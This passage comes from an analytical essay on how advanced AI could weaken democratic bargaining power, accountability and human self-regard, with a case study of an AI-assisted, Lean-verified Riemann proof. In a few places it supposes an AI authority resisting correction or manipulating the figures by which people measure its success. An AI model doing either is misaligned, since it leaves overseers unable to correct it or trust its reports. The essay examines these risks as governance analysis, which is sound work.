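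States funded by resources rather than taxes have also had very different results. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014 and were each ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty. Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to threats of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south, so he had reason to buy off his subjects.

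Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with advanced AI, because a government that can detect every plot and put down every uprising has no need to buy off its people. They find more hope in the example of Norway, which was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. They cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already highly democratic did not. Most leading AI companies are in the United States, which is also an old democracy.

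Norway is a weaker test than it appears, however. If oil supplies 30 per cent of the state's revenue, the other 70 per cent still comes from elsewhere, much of it from people who work. Norway also needs human soldiers, nurses and tax inspectors. So does Saudi Arabia, though it hires many of its workers from abroad. Norway shows that a well-run democracy can manage a windfall, but no democracy has yet had to survive when the state hardly needs its people.

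### Comparative advantage and the horse

Many economists would object that people will keep their jobs, because of a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one room. In the time it takes each of them to clean a room, the machine could write 10 reports but the person could write only one. The machine's owner therefore gains by having it write and paying a person up to the value of 10 reports for each room cleaned. People have a comparative advantage in cleaning even though the machine is better at both tasks.

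This example assumes that machines are scarce. If the owner can run another machine for $5 an hour, it will clean each room for 50 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that. Someone who cleans one room an hour will earn 50 cents an hour. Both sides still gain from trade, as comparative advantage predicts, but the worker cannot live on the wage if food and housing cost the equivalent of $3 for every hour worked.

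The historian Matthew Lowenstein uses horses to show how this can happen after a long period in which technology helps the weaker party. Railways increased demand for horses in the nineteenth century, although some people had predicted they would make horses useless. Trains carried many more goods and passengers, and horses still had to haul them to and from the station. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States collapsed only when lorries and tractors took over that work too, falling from a peak above 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1970. People were fond of horses, but not enough to set aside huge areas of land to feed animals they no longer needed.

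The comparison with horses suggests that wages could still fall after rising at first. But it is limited because horses never owned the land or voted on how to use it. A person who loses a job can live on property, a pension or public support, and can vote to increase that support. The history of horses therefore shows what may happen to people who have only their labour to sell, but not whether political rights would prevent it.

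People may lose political power even if they keep their jobs. Thompson expects people to continue doing mundane work for a superintelligence, but that work might make up only 10% of total output, in which case a government could let everyone strike and lose little.

### Rights that outlast their causes

Taking the vote away from people is harder than never granting it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the elite can never withdraw the vote. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that political parties, once formed, make it hard to exclude anyone. Elected ministers also need votes, regardless of what the voters produce. Few governments dare to cut pensions, even though pensioners no longer work. This shows that votes can protect people who have stopped producing, though it is an imperfect test because pensioners' working children also have an interest in those pensions.

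The record of rich democracies also supports this view. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But these richer countries all needed their workers, so the record cannot show whether wealth alone would have protected their democracies.

In poorer times, elites did withdraw the vote. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but in 1850 a conservative assembly took it away from 2.8 million of them. In Louisiana, more than 130,000 Black men were registered to vote in 1896. By 1904, after the state adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests, only 1,342 were. The US Constitution had forbidden racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but the federal government had stopped enforcing the ban. Louisiana's planters needed Black workers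 throughout this period. The case therefore counts against relying on written rights, and equally against assuming that people whose labour is needed can always defend their rights.

The threshold example can include the cost of abolition. Suppose a set of rights costs rulers 30 every year, and abolishing them would cost 40 once, in lawsuits, resignations and lost trade. Rulers who look only one year ahead will keep the rights, but those who expect to stay in power for several years will abolish them. AI could also lower the cost of abolition, because officials who resign in protest do little damage if software can replace them immediately.

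### Income without work

Several proposals would replace wages with another source of income. A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. A capital grant is a sum that each person owns and can invest. A public wealth fund holds shares and other assets for all citizens and may pay them a dividend. Taxes on AI companies' profits could help fund any of these.

The longest-running example is in Alaska, which created a fund for part of its oil revenue in 1976 and has paid every resident an equal yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu measured the dividend's effect on work by comparing Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that matched its employment trend before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend is too small to show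 what would happen if payments replaced wages entirely.

Recent proposals are also small compared with a wage. A US law of July 2025 gives every American child born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account containing $1,000. At 7 per cent a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, before inflation. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested that AI companies might hand over about 3 per cent of their revenue from each use of a model. On sales of $100 billion this would raise $3 billion, or about $12 for each American adult. A basic income of $1,000 a month for the same adults would cost more than $3 trillion a year. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. Such a fund could support people only if it acquired a substantial part of the AI economy, preferably before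 the shares became expensive.

Governments may also find AI profits hard to tax. Carvalho describes how a company can hold its intellectual property in a low-tax country and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, so the subsidiaries report little profit. He also imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays its workers and buys food, and the state taxes each transaction. If the family converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and ran its household, there would be no sales or wages to tax. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals.

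States can partly overcome these obstacles. Data centres need land and a power supply, so a state can find and tax them. It can also tax the land on which a family's robots grow food. Countries can also agree to tax together. In 2021 more than 130 governments backed a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. In 2025, however, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from central parts of it after pressure from the US government, which suggests that such agreements can weaken when the country with the most valuable companies objects.

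### Whether ownership can replace bargaining power

A share in a fund pays out only if other people honour the claim. Carvalho objects that supporters of basic income assume democratic institutions will survive the changes that make it necessary. Without those institutions, he sees no reason for the elite to keep paying.

Ownership might be safer than a welfare payment, because the rich depend on property law too. If a government seized the shares of ordinary citizens, large shareholders would wonder whether theirs were next. But governments have found ways to take ordinary citizens' assets without touching those of the rich. In 2008 Argentina nationalised the private pension accounts of some nine million people. The law covered only that kind of account, and it passed even though the savers could vote and strike.

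Alaska's dividend shows how a government can reduce a payment without confiscating anything. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and each resident received $1,022. The following year the state's supreme court ruled that legislators could decide the amount annually, regardless of the formula in the statute. The fund that pays the dividend now holds more than $100,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000, because most of the money the state withdraws pays for public services. Alaskans may reasonably prefer schools and roads to larger dividends, but their share of the fund gives them no say in that choice beyond their vote.

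Ownership gives people leverage if they can withhold something useful. A town that controlled a data centre could switch it off, but a citizen with a share in a national fund would have nothing to withhold. Households with their own solar panels and a capable AI system would also depend less on anyone's goodwill, if AI becomes as cheap as Carvalho thinks it might. But a government with an automated army could seize the data centre or the land under the solar panels. To prevent this, somebody with armed force would have to be willing to stop the government, or its machines would have to refuse the order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want armies to buy AI systems from several developers, so that no single company or official controls all of them.

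Timing may matter as much as the form of ownership. Alaskans amended the state constitution to protect the fund's principal in 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and no governor has been able to spend that principal. They left the dividend to ordinary law, and it lasted in its original form until the first serious shortage of money.

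## Holding to account a decision-maker one cannot follow

When Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend in 2016, every resident could see the cut in their payment, and two years later the state elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount. Most government decisions are harder to assess, so voters rely on auditors, judges, journalists and opposition politicians. These overseers have always had minds much like those of the officials they watch.

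Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, calls this likeness "cognitive comparability". In his preprint *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), he argues that theories of government depend on it, although theorists never stated it because it had always held. Hobbes's argument relies on a different kind of rough equality, in which the weak can kill the strong. Rost's requires that the governed can tell whether their governors are doing well. People might still be able to switch off an AI system long after they had lost the ability to judge its work.

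### What philosophers have asked of rulers

Rost finds the assumption in several theories of authority. In his later work, John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials therefore owe citizens "public reason", a justification that people of different faiths and philosophies can follow and assess. By this standard, a government could not justify restricting divorce by citing scripture, though it might by citing the welfare of children. If an AI system governed by reasoning that no human could follow, citizens could not tell whether its reasons were acceptable.

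Rost's verdict on legitimacy depends on why people could not follow a superintelligence. They may lack the tools to look inside the system, which Rost calls opacity and regards as an engineering problem. Or they may see every step and still be unable to grasp the reasoning, which he calls incomprehensibility. He expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people cannot. But he accepts that if the problem turned out to be opacity, better tools could solve it and his verdict would change.

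Philip Pettit's standard of non-domination requires that people can contest the power others hold over them, and they must recognise that a decision is arbitrary before they can contest it. People dominated by a human institution can narrow its mandate or replace its officials. Rost doubts that either remedy would work where the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl wrote the best-known modern case against guardianship. He argued that no identifiable group of people has the knowledge and virtue it requires. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, so that part of Dahl's argument could fail. The part about virtue would remain, since people would still need a way to find out whether the system deserved their trust.

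David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to give orders. A dietician who knows exactly what her neighbour should eat still has no right to padlock his fridge. By this reasoning, no level of intelligence gives an AI system the right to rule, although people could still choose to give it authority.

Joseph Raz's theory is the most favourable to rule by experts. On his account, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A captain entering an unfamiliar harbour has good reason to obey a local pilot whose ships arrive, even without knowing how the pilot reads the currents. But Raz, as Rost reads him, applies the theory only where people can assess the authority's record for themselves.

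### How institutions manage smaller gaps

Overseers can sometimes hold a more capable decision-maker to account, as they do with central banks. Few legislators could run monetary policy, but in Britain the government sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, and a separate statistics office measures inflation. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England must explain why in a public letter. Legislators can question the governor, and the government chooses the next one. When inflation passed 11 per cent in October 2022, people with no training in economics could see that the Bank had missed its target.

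The American case *State v. Loomis* shows what happens when overseers lack information that they could easily understand. Before sending Eric Loomis to prison, a Wisconsin judge consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Loomis could not examine how the program produced his score, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided that the scores came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence.

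COMPAS was opaque, but not beyond human understanding. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid later found that it predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had a few facts about each defendant. A simple formula using only age and previous convictions did about as well. The court's compromise was workable because judges could still form their own view of the defendant. If the program had been far better than any judge, overruling it would have looked reckless, and its advice might have become the decision in practice.

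In an emergency, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with sweeping powers for at most six months. By tradition, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, won the war in sixteen days and went home. Rost treats the dictator as the nearest historical parallel to an AI system that accepts correction it could resist. Dictators gave up power because the people around them expected it and could punish refusal. Those pressures failed once generals had armies loyal to them personally, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The parallel is limited because a dictator was more powerful than other Romans but no more intelligent, and the senators understood what Caesar was doing.

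### Rost's six tests

Rost combines these ideas into six tests for any proposal to give an AI system a role in government. He regards each as necessary, although he admits that existing institutions do not meet all six perfectly. He then applies them to a fairly modest proposal in which a superintelligence receives a limited task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers and may suspend or abolish the arrangement, which also lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job.

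| Test | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible right to rule, beyond mere skill | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Disclosure, justification and sanctions | Failure that technical progress might cure |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct the system or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might cure |
| Non-domination | The governed can contest and control its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
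| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot handle | Structural failure open to better design |
| Resilience | Government still works if the system fails | Structural failure open to better design |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would occur however engineers built the system. Subsidiarity fails because the system's mandate would tend to grow. Legislatures that saw the system do well at one task would hand it others, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because the action had worked. Rost thinks fixed limits and independent rulings on disputed boundaries could slow this growth. Resilience fails because everyone would depend on a single system, and having several might remedy this.

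Rost has no such remedy for legitimacy or non-domination. Rawls and Pettit assumed that people can follow the reasons their rulers give and recognise abuse, and Rost says nobody has yet worked out what justification or control would mean for people who cannot. He is less certain about corrigibility. A system might accept correction because it values doing so, but building such a system would require solving the alignment problem. Engineers might instead build restraints that no intelligence could get around, but nobody has shown how. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a system might decide for itself that it governs better when people trust it.

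### Why the checks would fail together

Today one check often works when another does not. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still summon its governor and the government can appoint someone else. Rost argues that under a radical gap in intelligence between citizens and the system making decisions, the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together, because citizens who cannot evaluate the system's decisions cannot assess its reasons, tell when it deserves a sanction or know what to contest. The other three tests would fail for separate reasons.

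Several overseers are more likely to catch a harmful decision if their mistakes are unrelated than if they all make the same ones. Suppose the decision has to get past a court, a parliamentary committee and a newspaper, each of which misses one such decision in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1 in 100. If they all misjudge the same decisions, the chance is 1 in 5. And if the decisions are beyond the judgement of all three, a fourth overseer with the same limits would miss them too.

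One objection is that Rost's result is circular. He took his tests from theories that require rulers to be understandable, then applied them to a ruler he had defined as impossible to understand. He answers that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so he has not rigged them to fail everything. But a gap counts as radical only once overseers can no longer judge performance, so the failure of the usual checks follows almost by definition. It is still an open question whether a gap between people and a superintelligence would have to be radical. The answer depends partly on the task, because people can sometimes judge work they could never have done.

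### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematics recently supplied an extreme example. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, predicts that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. The function encodes the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. As Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code with no comments.

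Two days later nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. He had warned in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times. Yet the volunteers who develop Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, had already certified the proof as correct on 21 November (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

They could do this because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Lean extends this to whole proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, and it rejects the proof if even one step doesn't. This check doesn't require understanding the argument's overall strategy.

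Mathematicians had needed this kind of help before. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees spent four years checking the proof and ended up "99%" sure it was correct. Hales then led a project to check every step by computer, which took until 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says he values mathematics for its consistency and unparalleled reliability.

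A successful check in Lean can still mislead. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explained how to test such claims in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities used his four criteria:

- The formal statement must express the real problem. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, from work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording.
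- The code must compile. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code must prove that exact statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two comparison programs confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
- The proof must not exploit a flaw in Lean, which has had at least one serious bug. Several kernels by different programmers, in different programming languages, all accepted it.

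The wording of the statement matters most when an AI system has written the code. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage by Buzzard quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. But a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily have believed that the whole paper was correct.

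None of the checks on the Riemann proof required anyone to trust Alpöge. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) provides the files and commands anyone can use to repeat them on a computer with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. The fastest check takes under four minutes. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted on 23 November that this was a joke. The admission annoyed people but did not affect the evidence for the proof.

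### Where the proof stood in December

People have since made the proof shorter, but they do not yet fully understand it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two versions, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Claude wrote all the code and explanatory text, and no mathematician had read the result through. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo was writing an explanation with AI's help, but his 265-page draft still had gaps. By the start of December two longer explanations had appeared, at 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI did much of the work on these too, and that nobody independent had reviewed the whole argument. Nobody had documented a serious error.

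The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, had not decided whether to pay. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the institute called the proof "formally verified" but expected the path to human understanding to be arduous. It added that its prize rules are based on both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. A similar distinction between correctness and understanding applies in politics. Raz might be satisfied with reliable evidence that an authority gets things right, but Rawls also wanted reasons that citizens could follow.

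### Why a policy has no such certificate

Software could check parts of a policy in the same way. Suppose an AI system rewrites the rules for unemployment benefit, and legislators want no one to lose more than 80 cents of benefit for each extra dollar they earn. The software could confirm this for every possible income, however complicated the rules. It could not confirm that 80 cents is the right limit or that the new rules will encourage people to look for work.

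Whether people look for work depends on facts about the world, and a valid argument can start from false premises. Xataka compares the Lean kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business. But accounts can add up even when the money is missing. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, and its auditors had approved those accounts for years.

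Outcomes are also hard to attribute. If unemployment falls after the reform, the reform may have worked or the world economy may have improved. Economists often compare places that adopted a policy with places that did not, but they could not do this if an authority acted everywhere at once. Rost adds that a superintelligence could predict how people would measure its success and influence the measurements. Human managers already do this. When English hospitals had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances so that the clock would not start. People could see the ambulances, but a more capable system might manipulate its figures without anyone noticing.

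The greatest difficulty is that people disagree about what a policy should achieve. ProPublica studied COMPAS scores in Florida and reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The developer replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group, 40 of whom reoffend, and 20 in the second, 16 of whom reoffend. In both groups, 80 per cent of those flagged reoffend. But the program has wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend (20 per cent), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5 per cent).

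A program that predicts imperfectly generally cannot equalise all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. No proof can settle which kind of equality matters more. Most political questions involve choices like this, whereas mathematicians could agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis meant without having a proof of it.

Governments can sometimes agree on a measure in advance, as Britain did with its inflation target. Overseers can then compare the central bank's results with a standard the bank did not choose, roughly as the definition in Mathlib allowed for the proof. Rost suggests confining any AI authority to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. But such measures are incomplete. A 2 per cent inflation target does not show who loses a job when the bank raises interest rates, so elected politicians still have to decide whether the target is worth the harm it causes.

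### Trust in doctors and engineers

People already trust experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and they are often right to do so. A patient under anaesthetic cannot supervise the operation, and few airline passengers could explain why a wing does not break. Such cases are a good reason to think that citizens need not personally understand every decision.

Other doctors, however, can judge surgeons on patients' behalf. In the early 1990s an anaesthetist at Bristol Royal Infirmary, Stephen Bolsin, became worried about deaths among children after heart surgery and began collecting figures. A public inquiry later estimated that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more babies died there after open-heart surgery than would have died at a typical English unit. Because such operations were dangerous everywhere, the inquiry had to compare Bristol's deaths with those at other hospitals. Bolsin also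 needed enough medical knowledge to become suspicious in the first place. Even so, it took years to stop the operations.

No human could judge a superintelligence's work by following its reasoning, as a colleague might. People could still judge it by results where it made many similar decisions and the results appeared quickly. For example, doctors could compare an AI system's skin cancer diagnoses with biopsies and build up a useful record within a few years. A system that advised on nuclear deterrence could not be tested this way, because one serious mistake might lead to nuclear war. Most important political decisions fall between these two cases, and many are made too rarely for their average results to be informative.

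Doctors also advise more often than they command. A competent adult can ask for a second opinion or refuse an operation, even foolishly, but an individual citizen cannot refuse a tax law. The example of doctors therefore supports taking advice from AI systems with good records much more than it supports letting them make binding decisions, which is Estlund's point about experts and bosses.

### If there were several AI authorities

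Rost assumes a single AI authority because it is the simplest case, and he accepts that several systems with different goals could change his results. Several systems would be more resilient, because the others could take over if one failed. They might also be easier to judge, because people could compare their results, as the Bristol inquiry compared hospitals. One system might also point to the exact line where another's plan goes wrong, and people could then confirm the error even if they would never have found it themselves. Governments might use rival AI advisers for this purpose without giving any of them authority.

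Using AI systems to check one another works only if they make different mistakes. The agreement between Lean kernels was strong evidence because different programmers had written them and each tested the same statement. AI systems that learned from similar data might share a blind spot, which would make their agreement weak evidence. If they disagreed about values or long-term predictions, no kernel could settle the dispute. People would have to choose between arguments they could not fully assess, and might choose the more persuasive system over the more accurate one.

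The reasoning of several authorities would be no easier to understand, so Rawls's requirement would still not be met. Pettit's might be partly met if people could dismiss one system with the help of another, but only as long as the other systems were willing to cooperate. In 44 BC Cicero backed the young Octavian, hoping to use him against Mark Antony. The following year the two rivals agreed to share power with a third general, Lepidus, and Octavian let Antony have Cicero killed.

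## How people react to being surpassed

Governments rely on ordinary people to vote, obey most laws and accept losing elections. AI could weaken that support without taking away anyone's job or rights, if being surpassed changed how people felt about themselves and their society. The argument has three steps. First, people lose standing because machines do better at the things others respected them for. Some then become resentful, while others stop seeing any purpose in their efforts. Finally, they stop supporting institutions, either by voting for politicians who attack those institutions or by no longer taking part. The process could stop at any step. Someone who has lost standing may not resent it, and a resentful person may still pay taxes and sit on juries.

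### Anomie and Freud's three blows

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim used the word anomie for a loss of shared norms, which leaves people unsure what they can expect from life. In *Suicide* (1897), he argued that any sudden change can cause it, because norms take time to adjust. Vienna had 141 suicides in 1872, the year before a stock market crash, and 216 in 1874. Durkheim thought sudden prosperity was as dangerous as sudden poverty, because it removes the limits on what people hope for. If he was right, AI could cause anomie even if it made everyone richer. But Feijun Luo and colleagues found in 2011 that American suicide rates between 1928 and 2007 generally rose in recessions and fell when the economy grew. This supports only the part of Durkheim's theory about hardship.

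A study of the Austrian village of Marienthal suggests that people who lose their purpose may neglect institutions instead of attacking them. The village's textile factory closed around 1930, and most families lost their work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel reported in 1933 that the villagers had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before, and that many dropped out of political organisations. The villagers were more resigned than rebellious. But they had also become very poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of lost purpose from those of lost wages.

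In 1917 Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt three blows to humanity's self-love. Copernicus had moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had shown that people descend from animals, and psychoanalysis had shown that they do not fully control their own minds. AI could be a fourth blow. *Maths et IA*, an article in the French magazine Revue21, uses the philosopher Günther Anders's term "Promethean shame" for what people feel when technology they created outdoes them.

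Neither Copernicus's theory nor Darwin's brought down a state. The Catholic Church suspended Copernicus's book in 1616 and tried Galileo in 1633, but the European governments that fell in that century fell over religion, taxes and succession. Freud may also have exaggerated how much Copernicus hurt human pride, since in medieval cosmology the centre of the universe was the lowest place, and Dante put hell there. Darwin's theory led to bans on teaching evolution, such as Tennessee's in 1925. It did more harm through people who cited it to justify ranking races or sterilising the "unfit", and those people showed little sign of injured pride.

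These cases offer limited reassurance about AI. The new astronomy changed what people believed about their place in the universe, but it did not compete with them for work or influence. Its effects also took generations to reach most people. Research on voters who feel that their group has lost status is more relevant, although those voters feel they have lost it to other people.

### Status threat and voting

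In *The politics of social status* (2017), Noam Gidron and Peter Hall examined surveys from 20 developed democracies that asked people to place themselves on a ten-point scale from the bottom to the top of society. Those who placed themselves lower were more likely to support right-wing populist parties. In many of these countries, men without a college degree had lost status relative to others since 1987. Gidron and Hall argue that economic and cultural changes together caused this decline, as secure manual jobs disappeared and society came to value education more. But the surveys recorded status and party support at the same time, so some supporters may have placed themselves lower because populist politicians had persuaded them that society looked down on them.

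Diana Mutz's *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018) draws on interviews with the same group of about 1,200 Americans in October 2012 and October 2016. People whose finances had worsened were no more likely than others to move towards Donald Trump. People who moved towards him tended to have become more favourable to hierarchy between groups, or to have changed their views on trade and China. Mutz concluded that white Americans feared losing their dominance at home and their country's dominance abroad.

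Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data the same year and concluded that economic interests might matter at least as much. Much of the disagreement is about whether opposition to trade is a sign of status threat. Mutz counted it as one, but a steelworker may oppose imports because they threaten his wages. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig later studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They found that people more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for status threat. Material loss therefore seems to have a separate effect, and the evidence does not show how people would vote if they lost status but kept their incomes.

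A voter who thinks immigrants have overtaken him can support a party that promises to deport them. If AI surpassed everyone, it would not change how people rank relative to one another in the same way, but some would lose more status than others. Lawyers and professors, whose status depends on being clever, could lose more than cleaners. They could also express their resentment differently, through the many laws and newspaper columns they write.

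### Experiments on AI and human identity

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested how people respond to news of AI's progress in *The AI Effect* (2023), a set of five studies with 5,111 participants. They began with a list of 20 human traits. People thought AI could share some of these traits, such as using logic and language, but regarded others as distinctively human, such as having a personality. In one experiment described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctive traits, such as morality and relationships, as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

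People can thus protect their self-regard by changing what they take pride in, which could prevent resentment. This change might also affect politics, since voters who consider morality the essence of being human have a reason to keep human judges, however clever machines become. But as Smith observes, valuing the human way of thinking does not make it more effective than AI. It is also unclear how long the change would last. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people will get used to AI's progress or keep finding new distinctions as machines acquire more of the traits on the list.

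A related defence is to think less of what machines produce. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same artwork less if it was labelled as made by AI, because they found it less creative and felt less awe. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

AI may also bring human groups closer together. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reported six studies with 3,312 people in *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* (2020). Participants who thought about robot workers became less prejudiced towards other races and religions, and more willing to accept members of those groups as leaders or relatives. In a simulated workplace, they also paid their own group and others more equally. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to "panhumanism", a sense that all humans belong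 to one group.

Other experiments found the reverse. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes work by the psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues in which people who feared automation were more likely to favour punitive immigration policies. When participants imagined a robot taking their own job, they were more likely to want immigrant workers to lose theirs first. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because thinking about robots in general could remind people what humans share, while imagining their own replacement could make them think about their competitors for the remaining jobs.

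People's reactions may also depend on the kind of AI. *AI-induced dehumanization* argues that when a machine appears to have a humanlike mind, people judge it as somewhat less than human and then judge real people by a similarly low standard. In one of the studies, described in LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, participants who saw robots display emotional behaviour such as dancing became more willing to support harsh working conditions, such as replacing employees' meals with shakes. But when robots had extreme abilities unlike anything human, participants saw real people as more human. Today's AI systems combine friendly conversation with an ability to prove theorems that is unlike any person's, so it is unclear from these studies which effect would prevail. The studies also measured opinions soon after a brief exposure, not how people voted or treated their colleagues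 a year later.

### Chess and Go players

Professional chess players have lived with stronger machines for almost thirty years. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov reacted angrily and suggested that human players had secretly helped the machine. Yet people kept playing chess, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022. Players now study with programs that would beat any of them, but using one during a game is cheating.

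Go players had a harder time at first. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. When he retired in 2019, he explained that even if he became number one again, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". His response fits lost purpose better than resentment, because he stopped playing even though people still admired him.

Professional Go players who kept competing after AI surpassed them played markedly better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using an AI program to estimate how much each move helped or harmed the player's chance of winning. After superhuman programs arrived, players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position,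 and these new moves were better on average than earlier novelties. Some of the improvement may reflect players learning the kinds of moves that AI programs prefer.

Chess and Go show that people can stay interested in an activity, and respect those who excel at it, long after machines have surpassed humans at it. But they cannot show how citizens would react to being surpassed, because nobody's vote and few people's wages depended on these games. Spectators pay to watch people compete, so a stronger machine does not replace the players. Tournament organisers can also ban machines without losing anything, whereas a company that bans them may lose its customers.

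### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

Mathematicians are a more relevant case, because universities employ them partly for their results. Earlier in 2026, some had asked AI systems to solve problems directly, but only as part of larger projects, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. One mathematician said people felt less threatened by AI as a powerful search engine than by systems that prove results themselves.

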